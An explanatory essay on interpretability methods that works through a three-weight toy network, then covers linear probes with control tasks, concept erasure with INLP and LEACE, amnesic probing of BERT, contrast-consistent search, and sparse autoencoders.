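# Feature extraction and structural analysis as ways of explaining what a neural network has learned

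## Represented, used, or costly to give up: three claims about a network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by changing them little by little to lower the loss, an error score on example data. For a language model, the loss is the average surprisal of the next token (a word or piece of a word), which is lower when the model gave that token a higher probability. As the network processes an input, it also computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The activations vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed once training has stopped.

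Anyone with a copy of a network can inspect all of these numbers and still have no idea what it has learned. Interpretability research tries to find out, and much of it describes networks in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that researchers take the network to represent, usually as a direction in its activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of the numbers in a layer. "This text is in French" might be one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review with twenty-nine authors from most of the groups active in the field, concede that nobody has a satisfying formal definition of a feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that even very large computed dictionaries of candidate features are not yet a reliable inventory of what a trained model contains.

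Broadly, there are two ways to describe what a trained network has learned. Feature extraction produces a list of the properties the network represents, or a graph of how they interact. Structural analysis looks for regularities that the network cannot break without performing worse. The difference matters because the two approaches can give conflicting descriptions of the same network, even a very small one.

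### Three claims that come apart

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model has picked up on its user's level of expertise. She may mean that the model represents the level, in the sense that she can work it out from the activations. She may mean that the model uses it, so that changing the level in the activations would change the reply. Or she may mean that the model depends on it, so that removing the information hurts performance, which does not easily recover. People often treat these claims as interchangeable, but evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

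*Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) describes a model in which a partner's expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, yet intervening on it at that layer did not affect the output. Injecting the same difference in activations past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect. The study used one model and a synthetic corpus built from 28 base conversations, so the particular layers probably mean little for other networks. Activations can also affect the output when the relevant information is hard to read from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches) trained to count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in the activations of object patches from another image flipped the predicted count, although classifiers trained on those activations could recover little about the count. In the final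 layer, the count was easy to read from the object patches, but swapping their activations did not change the prediction.

*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines encoding as a weaker condition than decodability. Activations encode a property if they share information with it above some threshold. They make it decodable if a readout from a specified family can recover it to within a set error, so a property can be decodable for a flexible readout but not for a linear one. For example, an activation that holds the square of a number encodes that number, but no readout can recover its sign. A property is unused if forcing it to different values leaves the distribution of the network's predictions unchanged. A classifier can therefore carry a decodable property that it doesn't use, because its prediction depends only on something else.

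The inference from "used" to "costly to give up" gets less attention, and it fails too. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, borrow a case from the neuroscience of birdsong. If experimenters suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. If they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. So the song in some sense depended on the region on the day of the experiment, yet the bird could lose it. Hu and colleagues note a similar effect in language models. When researchers ablate a part, replacing its output with zero, an average or a value from another input, later parts of the model partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. Hu and colleagues conclude that an effect on behaviour shows that a part matters causally but doesn't establish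 its role. The case bears just as much on whether a part is costly to give up, because the size of an effect depends on whether the rest of the system has had a chance to adjust.

### A network with three weights

All of this is easier to see in a network small enough to solve by hand. Let the inputs a and b be independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal chance. The network has three hidden units, numbers it computes on the way to the output, and their activations are h = (a, a, b): two copies of a and one of b. The output is

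w1·h1 + w2·h2 + w3·h3

and the target is simply a. Training adjusts only the three weights. The error on any input is the output minus a, or (w1 + w2 − 1)a + w3·b, and its square is

(w1 + w2 − 1)²a² + 2(w1 + w2 − 1)w3·ab + w3²b².

Both a² and b² always equal 1. The product ab is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the middle term averages out to zero. The mean squared loss is therefore

(w1 + w2 − 1)² + w3².

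Training starts with all three weights at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of the loss is 2(w1 + w2 − 1) for both w1 and w2, so the two weights rise equally until they add up to 1. The result is w = (0.5, 0.5, 0), with a loss of zero.

In this trained network, the first two weights sum to 1, the third is zero, and the first two are equal. The equality is only a result of where training started, though it is arguably the most noticeable of the three regularities. The weights (0.9, 0.1, 0) give exactly the same output on every input, and so the same loss. Training would have ended there had it started from (0.8, 0, 0), because gradient descent never changes the difference between w1 and w2. By contrast, any departure from w1 + w2 = 1 or from w3 = 0 raises the loss. Changing another weight cannot offset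 the increase, because the loss is a sum of two squares and neither square can fall below zero.

A commitment is a regularity in a network's weights, activations or outputs such that violating it harms the network's performance clearly more than a matched change that preserves it. The toy network has two commitments, w1 + w2 = 1 and w3 = 0. It also satisfies w1 = w2, but that is not a commitment.

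Feature extraction shows that h1 and h2 both represent a, and h3 represents b. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from activations, would recover b from h3 without error. Yet the network ignores b, because w3 = 0. Ignoring b is one of the two things the network is committed to, but no unit or direction represents it, and h3, the only unit related to b, suggests that the network uses b.

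A graph of features would show that the network doesn't use b, because the connection between b and the output would be missing, but it would not show whether adding that connection would increase the loss. Suppose the training data had been different and b had always equalled a. All three hidden units would then carry the same number, and the loss would be (w1 + w2 + w3 − 1)². The weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) would still be a perfect solution with the same connection missing, but (0.35, 0.35, 0.3) would be just as good. The graph would look the same in both cases, but "ignore b" would be a commitment only with the original data.

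The toy network also contains something that is used but easy to give up. Setting h1 to zero reduces the output to half of a and gives a loss of 0.25, so by the ordinary standard of ablation experiments, h1 matters. But increasing w2 from 0.5 to 1 then returns the loss to zero without h1. If both copies of a are removed, the loss rises to 1, and no value of w3 can reduce it because b carries no information about a. The network therefore depends on a, but not on either copy in particular.

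Which weight changes raise the loss depends on more than the function the network computes. In this small example, the two commitments, that the weights on a sum to 1 and that the weight on b is zero, are together equivalent to zero loss, so to some extent they restate the task of outputting a. But if there had been only one copy of a, the network could have computed the same function with no free direction, and a different set of changes would have raised the loss. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) establishes more generally, for a class of idealised programs, that two algorithms that make identical predictions can respond differently to small changes in their code.

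### Controls and kinds of cost

Any network breaks if it is damaged enough, so a rise in loss after a change is evidence only when compared with the effect of a similar change elsewhere. The cost of violation must therefore compare the rise in loss (or the change in another measure) when a regularity is broken with the result of a matched control, usually a random change of equal size.

In the toy network, every number in the comparison is exact. The table shows the effect of moving the trained weights a distance of 0.2 in different directions.

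| Change | New weights | What it breaks | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise w1 and w2 together | (0.64, 0.64, 0) | w1 + w2 = 1 | 0.08 |
| Raise w3 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.2) | w3 = 0 | 0.04 |
| Raise w1, lower w2 equally | (0.64, 0.36, 0) | w1 = w2 | 0 |
| Random direction (average) | varies | usually all three | 0.04 |

The random change in the last row is a misleading control for w3 = 0. Breaking w3 = 0 raises the loss by 0.04, and a random change of the same size also raises it by 0.04 on average, so comparing the two would wrongly suggest that w3 = 0 is nothing special. Two of the three independent directions raise the loss, and a random change nearly always moves along both, breaking w1 + w2 = 1 as well as w3 = 0 itself. The right control is a change of the same length that preserves the known commitments, as in the third row, where the loss doesn't rise. In a large network, a random change may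 be an adequate control if only a small minority of directions raise the loss. Whether that is so is an empirical question, which is one reason to ask what experimenters compared a reported increase with.

Filan (2024) uses a matched control in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*. He divided image classifiers into clusters of neurons with strong connections inside the cluster and weak ones outside it, then removed clusters and measured the drop in accuracy. Accuracy drops alone can't show whether a cluster matters more than other neurons, so for each cluster he also removed random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. On his scale, 1 means that a cluster mattered as much as a random group. With one clustering method, clusters averaged about 1.2 in a network trained on the large ImageNet dataset and about 0.7 in one trained on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset,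 so on average the CIFAR-10 clusters mattered less than random groups. Across the networks, though, Filan found more highly damaging clusters than expected by chance, so the method did detect some structure.

Researchers measure how much a network's performance suffers when it gives something up in several ways. The most obvious measure is the increase in loss, but that number is hard to interpret by itself, so it sometimes helps to convert it into an equivalent reduction in training computation. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with approximate reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

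A second measure is the shift in outputs, which can detect a change that leaves the loss the same. For example, a slightly imperfect version of the toy network, with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), has a loss of 0.04. Changing the last weight to −0.2 leaves the loss at 0.04 but moves the output by 0.4 on every input, because the network now makes different errors of the same overall size.

We can also measure how much training it takes to reverse a change. If we push w3 away from zero in the toy network and resume training, gradient descent brings it back. If we move the weights to (0.9, 0.1, 0), further training leaves them unchanged because the slope there is zero. For a large model, whose loss nobody can write down as a formula, the amount of training it takes to remove or restore a behaviour may be the only practical measure. It is ambiguous, though, because it depends on the learning rate and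 the data, which are not properties of the trained network.

How much worse a network does when it gives up a property depends on the choice of data and score. The case in which b always equals a has already shown how the data matter. The score matters too, because many training procedures add a small penalty on the squares of the weights. The squares of (0.5, 0.5, 0) sum to 0.5 and those of (0.9, 0.1, 0) to 0.82, so with this penalty w1 = w2 would become a commitment, though a weak one. A claim about what a network is committed to is incomplete without the data, the score, the control and the size of the change.

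### Where the structural idea comes from

"Structural analysis" and "commitment", as defined above, are working labels for methods that several research groups developed for their own purposes. No school uses the two words in quite this way, but the underlying idea has appeared in various places, at very different levels of rigour.

Its most careful statement comes from Murfet and Troiani, who work from the theory that a system reveals its internal structure through its responses to perturbation. They study Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules, and let the machine that executes the table misread entries with some small probability. These probabilities turn a discrete program into a point in a continuous space, which makes it possible to study which small changes matter. One of their examples is a program that accepts any string containing the letter A. Its code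 can vary in thirty directions. When the program runs for two steps on six short inputs, twenty-four of these directions have no effect on the loss, at least to second order (that is, the loss has no curvature along them). Two more are combinations of errors that cancel each other, as raising w1 and lowering w2 do in the toy network, although both combinations point outside the space of legitimate programs. Only the remaining four directions increase the loss.

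Murfet and Troiani draw from this a philosophy they call structural Bayesianism. Bayesian statistics weighs a candidate model by how well it and slight variations of it predict. Variations of a program are changes to its parts, so the method favours some internal organisations over others, even among programs that predict equally well. The mathematical background is singular learning theory, the statistics of models whose best settings form connected sets instead of isolated points. For neural networks, as opposed to Turing machines, Murfet and Troiani propose the link between internal structure and geometry as a hypothesis. A two-step program with thirty adjustable directions is also much simpler than a language model.

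Filan draws a related contrast between two pictures of deep learning from a standard textbook. In one, each layer represents properties of the input, and the interpreter tries to find out which ones. In the other, the network is a multi-step computer program, and some of its activations may work like a counter or a pointer, keeping the computation in order without describing anything in the input. Filan mostly favors the program picture. "Ignore b" fits that picture, since there are many things a program does not do.

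The loosest version is an analogy. *Have You Tried Thinking About It As Crystals?*, an online essay written with the help of a language model, compares training to crystallisation. In this analogy, a network starts with "no commitment to particular features", and structure that forms later in training depends on structure that formed early. Fine-tuning is like reheating the crystal, so that the surface melts and sets again while the depths stay frozen. The essay puts average confidence in its claims at 60 to 75 per cent and leaves open whether its specific predictions hold up. One commenter objected that a crystal has long-range order in a precise sense that knowledge may lack, and that a fact, unlike an atom, can sit in two structures at once. The analogy is best treated as a source of hypotheses. One that the toy network leaves out is that breaking a regularity may do damage because of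 what training later built on it.

Both words also have other uses that are easy to confuse with these. In philosophy of science, a structuralist holds that science captures relations more securely than it does objects. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025) sorts machine-learning papers by their "ontological commitments" in that tradition. These are researchers' commitments about what exists, and a network's weights have no bearing on them. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures commitment in another sense, the moment at which a model's preference for an answer settles before it has written the answer down.

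Feature extraction and structural analysis overlap and can complement each other. Both study finished networks. Researchers who study circuits, the subsets of a network's parts credited with a particular behaviour, already ablate parts and measure the damage. Filan places this work on the program side of his contrast. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which calls its own approach structural inference, treats circuit discovery as complementary because its methods can identify an interesting pattern, which circuit analysis can then break down. Murfet is also one of the twenty-nine co-authors on the review by Sharkey and colleagues. The review criticises dictionary methods on grounds that structural researchers could share, arguing that these methods describe a network's activations, while the mechanisms that produce the activations lie in the weights.

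## Decoding evidence: probes, and what happens when the decoded information is erased

Probing was one of the first systematic ways of finding out what a network represents. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), places probing's heyday between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many properties they could read from activations, such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length. Most of the networks they studied are now of historical interest, but researchers still use probing, and the arguments about what it shows also apply to current models.

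A linear probe is easy to build. The researcher collects inputs whose property she already knows, such as sentences with each word tagged as a noun, verb and so on. She runs them through the network without changing its weights and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits a linear function that gives each possible label a score v·h + c, by multiplying each activation by a coefficient and adding up the results plus a constant. Training adjusts v and c until the right label tends to get the highest score. Finally, she measures the probe's accuracy on inputs she didn't use for training and compares it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

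In the toy network from the previous section, where h = (a, a, b) and the trained weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0), we can write down the probe's error exactly. A probe for a that minimises squared error has the loss

(v1 + v2 − 1)² + v3² + c²

and a probe for b has the loss

(v1 + v2)² + (v3 − 1)² + c².

Both can reach zero, the first with v = (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the second with v = (0, 0, 1). Both properties are therefore perfectly decodable, whereas guessing would be right half the time. Neither formula contains the network's own weights w1, w2 and w3, so the probes would have scored just as well before the network's training began, or if the network had learned to output b instead of a. A probe's score depends on what information reaches a layer, regardless of how the rest of the network uses it.

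The product ab shows the opposite problem. It equals h1 times h3, but the best linear probe under squared error always predicts zero. A more flexible probe would easily decode ab, but because the probe would do the multiplication itself, it is less clear whether this would be a discovery about the network.

### How much of the score belongs to the probe

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They tested probes on the language model ELMo, using the standard task of assigning each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Because the tags are random, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as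 its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of 4.5. The extra tenth of a point on the real tags provides almost no information about ELMo, because the larger probe can learn almost any labelling of words. Shrinking its hidden layer to ten units lowered its score on the random tags to 80.6, but its score on the real tags fell only to 97.2. When the task was to find each word's grammatical parent, the 1,000-unit probe did slightly better on the random version than on the real one.

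Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. On parts of speech, probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than probes on the first (96.6 against 97.2) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small lead in accuracy may only mean that word identity is easier to read there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task mainly rewards memorisation. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal control probe is a lookup table. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model reached 74.48 per cent on a control task, only 19.8 points below its score on the real one. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although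 the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a network's activations cannot help with random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with the probe's help, which takes the probe's complexity into account, and reports that this measure needs less tuning.

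Control tasks are still used. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching (copying an activation from one run of a model into another) will succeed. The activations come from the model's written reasoning, and patching succeeds more often with those from early positions than with those from late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. On held-out examples, all 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat this control in AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. The average margin was 0.28 for Llama and 0.26 for Qwen. Each probe was limited to one task and one layer, so these margins are little evidence of how well it would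 do on a new task.

### Properties that the task does not need

A perfectly selective probe would still find b in the toy network. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, looked for the same thing in networks trained on real sentences to decide whether one follows from another. They took a large dataset and kept only the sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help predict the answer. They trained some networks on these pairs and others, for comparison, on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then probed both groups for tense using separate sentences.

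Training on past-tense pairs instead of mixed ones made almost no difference to the probe's accuracy. In one network design, the probe identified the tense correctly 82.8 per cent of the time after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9 per cent after training on mixed ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The results were similar for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

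Some of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense in that design fell to between 61 and 64 per cent, still above chance, and training on past-tense pairs again made little difference. They also built an artificial task in which the network compared the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe identified the strings containing c with accuracy considerably above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information, which suggests that networks retain it partly because they have spare capacity.

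None of this should be surprising, because ordinary training penalises wrong answers, and a network that encodes tense without using it gives no more wrong answers than one that discards it. Ravichander and colleagues say that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one. That seems right, provided the probe was flexible enough to find the information if it was there, since a network cannot use information that its activations lack.

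### Erasing a property

Erasure removes a property that a probe has decoded, to measure how much worse the network performs without it. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the property, then removes the component of every activation vector along the probe's direction, so that the probe's output no longer varies. A new probe trained on what remains often still succeeds, because several directions may carry part of the property. INLP therefore repeats these steps with new probes until no linear probe does better than guessing.

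The toy network shows why one round may not be enough. A probe with v = (1, 0, 0) reads a without error from h1. Removing that direction leaves (0, a, b), and a second probe can still read a from this. Only a second round removes a completely.

"Erased" here means that a linear probe can no longer recover the information, though a nonlinear one might. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on word vectors to remove the difference between words with male and female associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85 per cent. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) later found that a single well-chosen projection blocks linear probes about as well as the 35 rounds do and changes the rest of the space less.

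*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, replaces the rounds with a formula. It rests on a theorem that linear predictors can do no better than a constant guess if and only if the average activations are the same for every value of the property. The theorem covers all convex losses, which include squared error and the usual training loss for classifiers. One half of the proof compares the real data with a version in which each input's activations are replaced by the average for all inputs with the same value of the property. For a convex loss, the error of an average is never greater than the average of the errors, so a linear predictor does at least as well on the group averages as on the real data. If the averages are equal, the predictor gives the same output for every group, so it can't beat a constant guess on the real data.

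Many edits would make the averages equal, and LEACE chooses the one that changes the activations least in mean square. For a yes-or-no property z, its formula reduces to

r(h) = h − c·(ẑ/s).

Here ẑ is the best linear prediction of z from the activations, with its average subtracted, s is the variance of ẑ, and c lists the covariance of each activation with z. In the toy network, where the probes scored perfectly on both a and b, erasing b turns (a, a, b) into (a, a, 0). The network still outputs a, so the loss stays at 0. Erasing a leaves (0, 0, b), which raises the loss to 1.

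### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran this test on the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They used INLP to erase one linguistic property at a time from the final layer, passed the edited activations to the part of the model that chooses a word, and counted how often it chose the right one. As a control, they separately removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. Without any edit, BERT was right about 94 per cent of the time, but the task was easier because the word was visible in the input. The table gives percentages, except for the number of directions removed.

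| Erased property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
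| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

In the two bottom rows, a probe finds the boundaries of phrases far more often than guessing would, yet erasing them very slightly improves the model's performance. The large drop in the top row shows little, because BERT's layers have 768 dimensions and removing any 738 directions ruins the model's performance. Erasing grammatical relations in particular lowers it by only five points more.

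Elazar and colleagues conclude that a probe's accuracy does not correlate with the importance of the property. Their rank correlation across the six properties is close to zero, with a p-value of 0.87. This conclusion is less well supported than the result on phrase boundaries. The reported coefficient matches the one for raw drops in word accuracy, which include the damage that random removal also causes. Subtracting the random control from each row of the same table gives a rank correlation of about 0.6. Six properties are too few to establish whether accuracy and importance are correlated.

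The loss of accuracy also depends on the input. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, so that it had to work from context, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while random removal lowered it by 0.4. Erasing coarse part-of-speech categories affected some words much more than others, cutting accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82 to 17 per cent, but on nouns only from 43 to 34. In place of "and", "of" and "a", BERT now predicted words like "rotate", "say" and "final".

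### Correlated properties, and information that comes back

Erasing one property may damage others that correlate with it. Elazar and colleagues tried to check for this by giving the model the correct values of the erased property as an extra input and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovered, they took the loss of that property to be enough to explain the damage. Accuracy recovered for most properties, but not for grammatical relations.

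How far can we trust these controls? Suppose that in the toy network b agrees with a on 80 per cent of inputs instead of half. The covariance of a and b is then 0.6. Training still ends at (0.5, 0.5, 0), since b adds nothing once a is available, so the network ignores b exactly as before. But now c = (0.6, 0.6, 1), and erasing b with LEACE turns the activations into

(a − 0.6b, a − 0.6b, 0).

The output is off by 0.6 on every input, and the loss is 0.36. Removing one random direction raises the loss by only 0.23 on average, so the random control wrongly suggests that the network uses b. The other control wrongly suggests the same, because the loss returns to zero if we then hand b back and refit the output weights. INLP raises the loss to 1 because, after removing h3, it also removes a, which still predicts b 80 per cent of the time. Handing b back would then lower the loss only to 0.64,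 so the second control would reveal the problem.

The edited activations also still contain b. The quantity a − 0.6b takes a different value for each of the four combinations of a and b, so a nonlinear layer could recover b exactly. Even a linear probe can recover b if the inputs are limited to those with a = 1, where the value is 0.4 when b is +1 and 1.6 when b is −1. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of this leak: erasing gender across a whole dataset of biographies might still leave it readable among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main eraser, contrasts protection over a whole dataset with protection inside each group that the task distinguishes. It adds that some linear scores can still be informative when measured by AUROC, even if the averages are equal, because the theorem behind LEACE concerns convex losses and AUROC measures ranking. An erasure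 that passes a test on a whole dataset may therefore fail on a subset of the same data or under a different measure.

Real networks do recover erased information. Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's layers and probed the later ones. When the word was visible, erasure from any of the first seven layers left later probes only 6 to 13 points below their usual accuracy, while erasure from higher layers left them 17 to 46 points below. When the word was hidden, the pattern was reversed, and after erasure from the second layer, probes on every later layer did little better than guessing. If erasing a property from one layer barely hurts a network's performance, the network may not have needed the property, or it may have worked it out again from what was left.

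The result also depends on the erasure method. *LEACE* repeats the experiment on BERT one layer at a time. INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left parts of speech partly decodable, whereas LEACE removed 17. Erasure did the most harm at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it did little until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Using INLP alone would therefore have placed BERT's use of parts of speech in the first half of the network instead of the second. Linear probes, however, decode parts of speech best from layers earlier than those where LEACE did the most harm.

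Because LEACE disturbs so little, it can also be applied at every layer, which keeps later layers from restoring the property in a form that a linear probe could read. *LEACE* reports results from this procedure on seven language models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. In the smallest LLaMA model, erasing part-of-speech information at every layer raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing equally many random directions left it at 0.69. An older eraser raised the loss to 3.24, so most of the increase with that method came from damage to something else.

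That is good evidence that these models depend on linearly readable information about parts of speech, or on something closely tied to it. The size of the increase in loss is harder to interpret. In the largest Pythia model, the loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20, while a predictor that uses only token frequencies would score 2.66 on the same text. Lack of information cannot by itself make a model worse than that, because a model that made the best use of the remaining information would do at least as well as the frequency predictor. Part of the rise must come from later layers receiving activations unlike those in training, since the experiment did not retrain these layers. Another difficulty is that the control matches only the number of directions removed. A random direction may carry much less of the variation in the activations than one that separates nouns from verbs.

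### Searching for a concept by its logical shape

All of these probes need labels, which is a serious limitation if the aim is to find out whether a model knows something that its users do not, or whether it is telling them the truth. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method intended to work without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

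CCS takes a yes-or-no question such as "Are cats mammals?" and forms two texts, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No". It records the model's activations for each. To keep the probe from simply detecting the last word, it subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. A linear probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two terms:

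(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe could achieve this by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term rewards confidence. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and with both at 0.5 it is 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so in their evaluations Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

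Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. With one model excluded because it had already trained on most of the datasets, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 67.2 for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7 for a probe trained with labels. In another test, they put wrongly answered questions before the real one. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8. They also found that the probes transferred between unrelated tasks.

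An online essay by Hänni, written on behalf of a small research team, generalises the idea to other concepts. The proposed method is to write down the relations that a concept satisfies, turn them into a loss, and search the activations for something that fits. Truth should respect rules of inference as well as negation. Utilities should combine across lotteries in proportion to the odds. In a network trained to simulate physics, a conserved quantity such as energy should stay constant over time but differ between situations. Hänni reports that the team had not yet run any of the proposed experiments, and notes that the test for utility is problematic because the expected value of any quantity combines across lotteries in the same way.

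CCS has the same difficulty. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such a probe exists, but not that a linear function of the activations can express it or that training would find it. That depends on which properties stand out in the activations.

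So Farquhar and colleagues made other properties stand out. They gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and appended "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. Accuracy on the reviews dropped to chance. CCS gave different results from different random starting points, and a substantial number of its probes separated Banana from Shed perfectly. In a less artificial version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Her opinion was arguably the right way to complete the text, because the prompt also said that everyone agrees with Alice and copies her answers, and it ended with "I think it is". But a further experiment described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her opinion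 on the questions where those views applied.

The logical condition may contribute little to CCS's results. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS makes similar predictions to a method that ignores consistency and takes the direction along which the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations vary most. They cite an estimate that this simpler method is 97 to 98 per cent as effective in the original experiments. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, the last word. Both methods then seem to pick up whatever is prominent among the remaining differences, which, as *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes, need not be knowledge.

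A probe can be trained to find a logical relation instead of a label, by requiring that its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to one. This resembles structural analysis, but the requirement applies only to the probe. If the probabilities don't add up to one, the probe's loss rises and the model's own loss doesn't change. To show that the model relies on treating the two as opposites, an experimenter would have to break the relation inside the model and measure how its predictions change.

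## Dictionary evidence: sparse autoencoders and the dispute over single neurons

A probe can only look for a property that somebody has already thought of or, in the case of CCS, something that fits a prespecified logical relation. Dictionary methods try to extract a list of properties from the activations without naming any in advance. The obvious list would have one entry for each neuron (a single hidden unit, such as h1 in the toy network). Most researchers gave up on that list because many neurons respond to inputs that seem to have nothing in common. One neuron in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) treats them as widespread in large language models.

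The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. Two neurons can hold three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Reading along the first direction gives 1, and reading along either of the others gives −0.5, a false signal that the network can remove by replacing negative numbers with zero. When the first two features occur together, the reading for each is only 0.5. But if each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, two of them coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the network can store the extra feature with little interference. Each neuron then responds to more than one feature, which makes it harder to interpret.

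However, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that superposition is only one explanation for the polysemanticity observed in neurons. Two neurons would also both respond to two features if those features were stored along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), even though there are no more features than neurons.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo superposition. Researchers record a model's activations h at one layer for a large number of inputs and train the SAE to rebuild them from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed direction d of length 1 and a strength z that depends on the input. An encoder computes all the strengths at once:

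z = ReLU(Wh + c).

Training sets the numbers in W and c, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. A decoder then adds up the directions in proportion to their strengths,

ĥ = z1·d1 + z2·d2 + …,

usually with a constant added. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z1 + z2 + …).

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty on the total strength, weighted by λ, which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions long. A common variant, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths. Neither version's objective includes the model's own loss or output.

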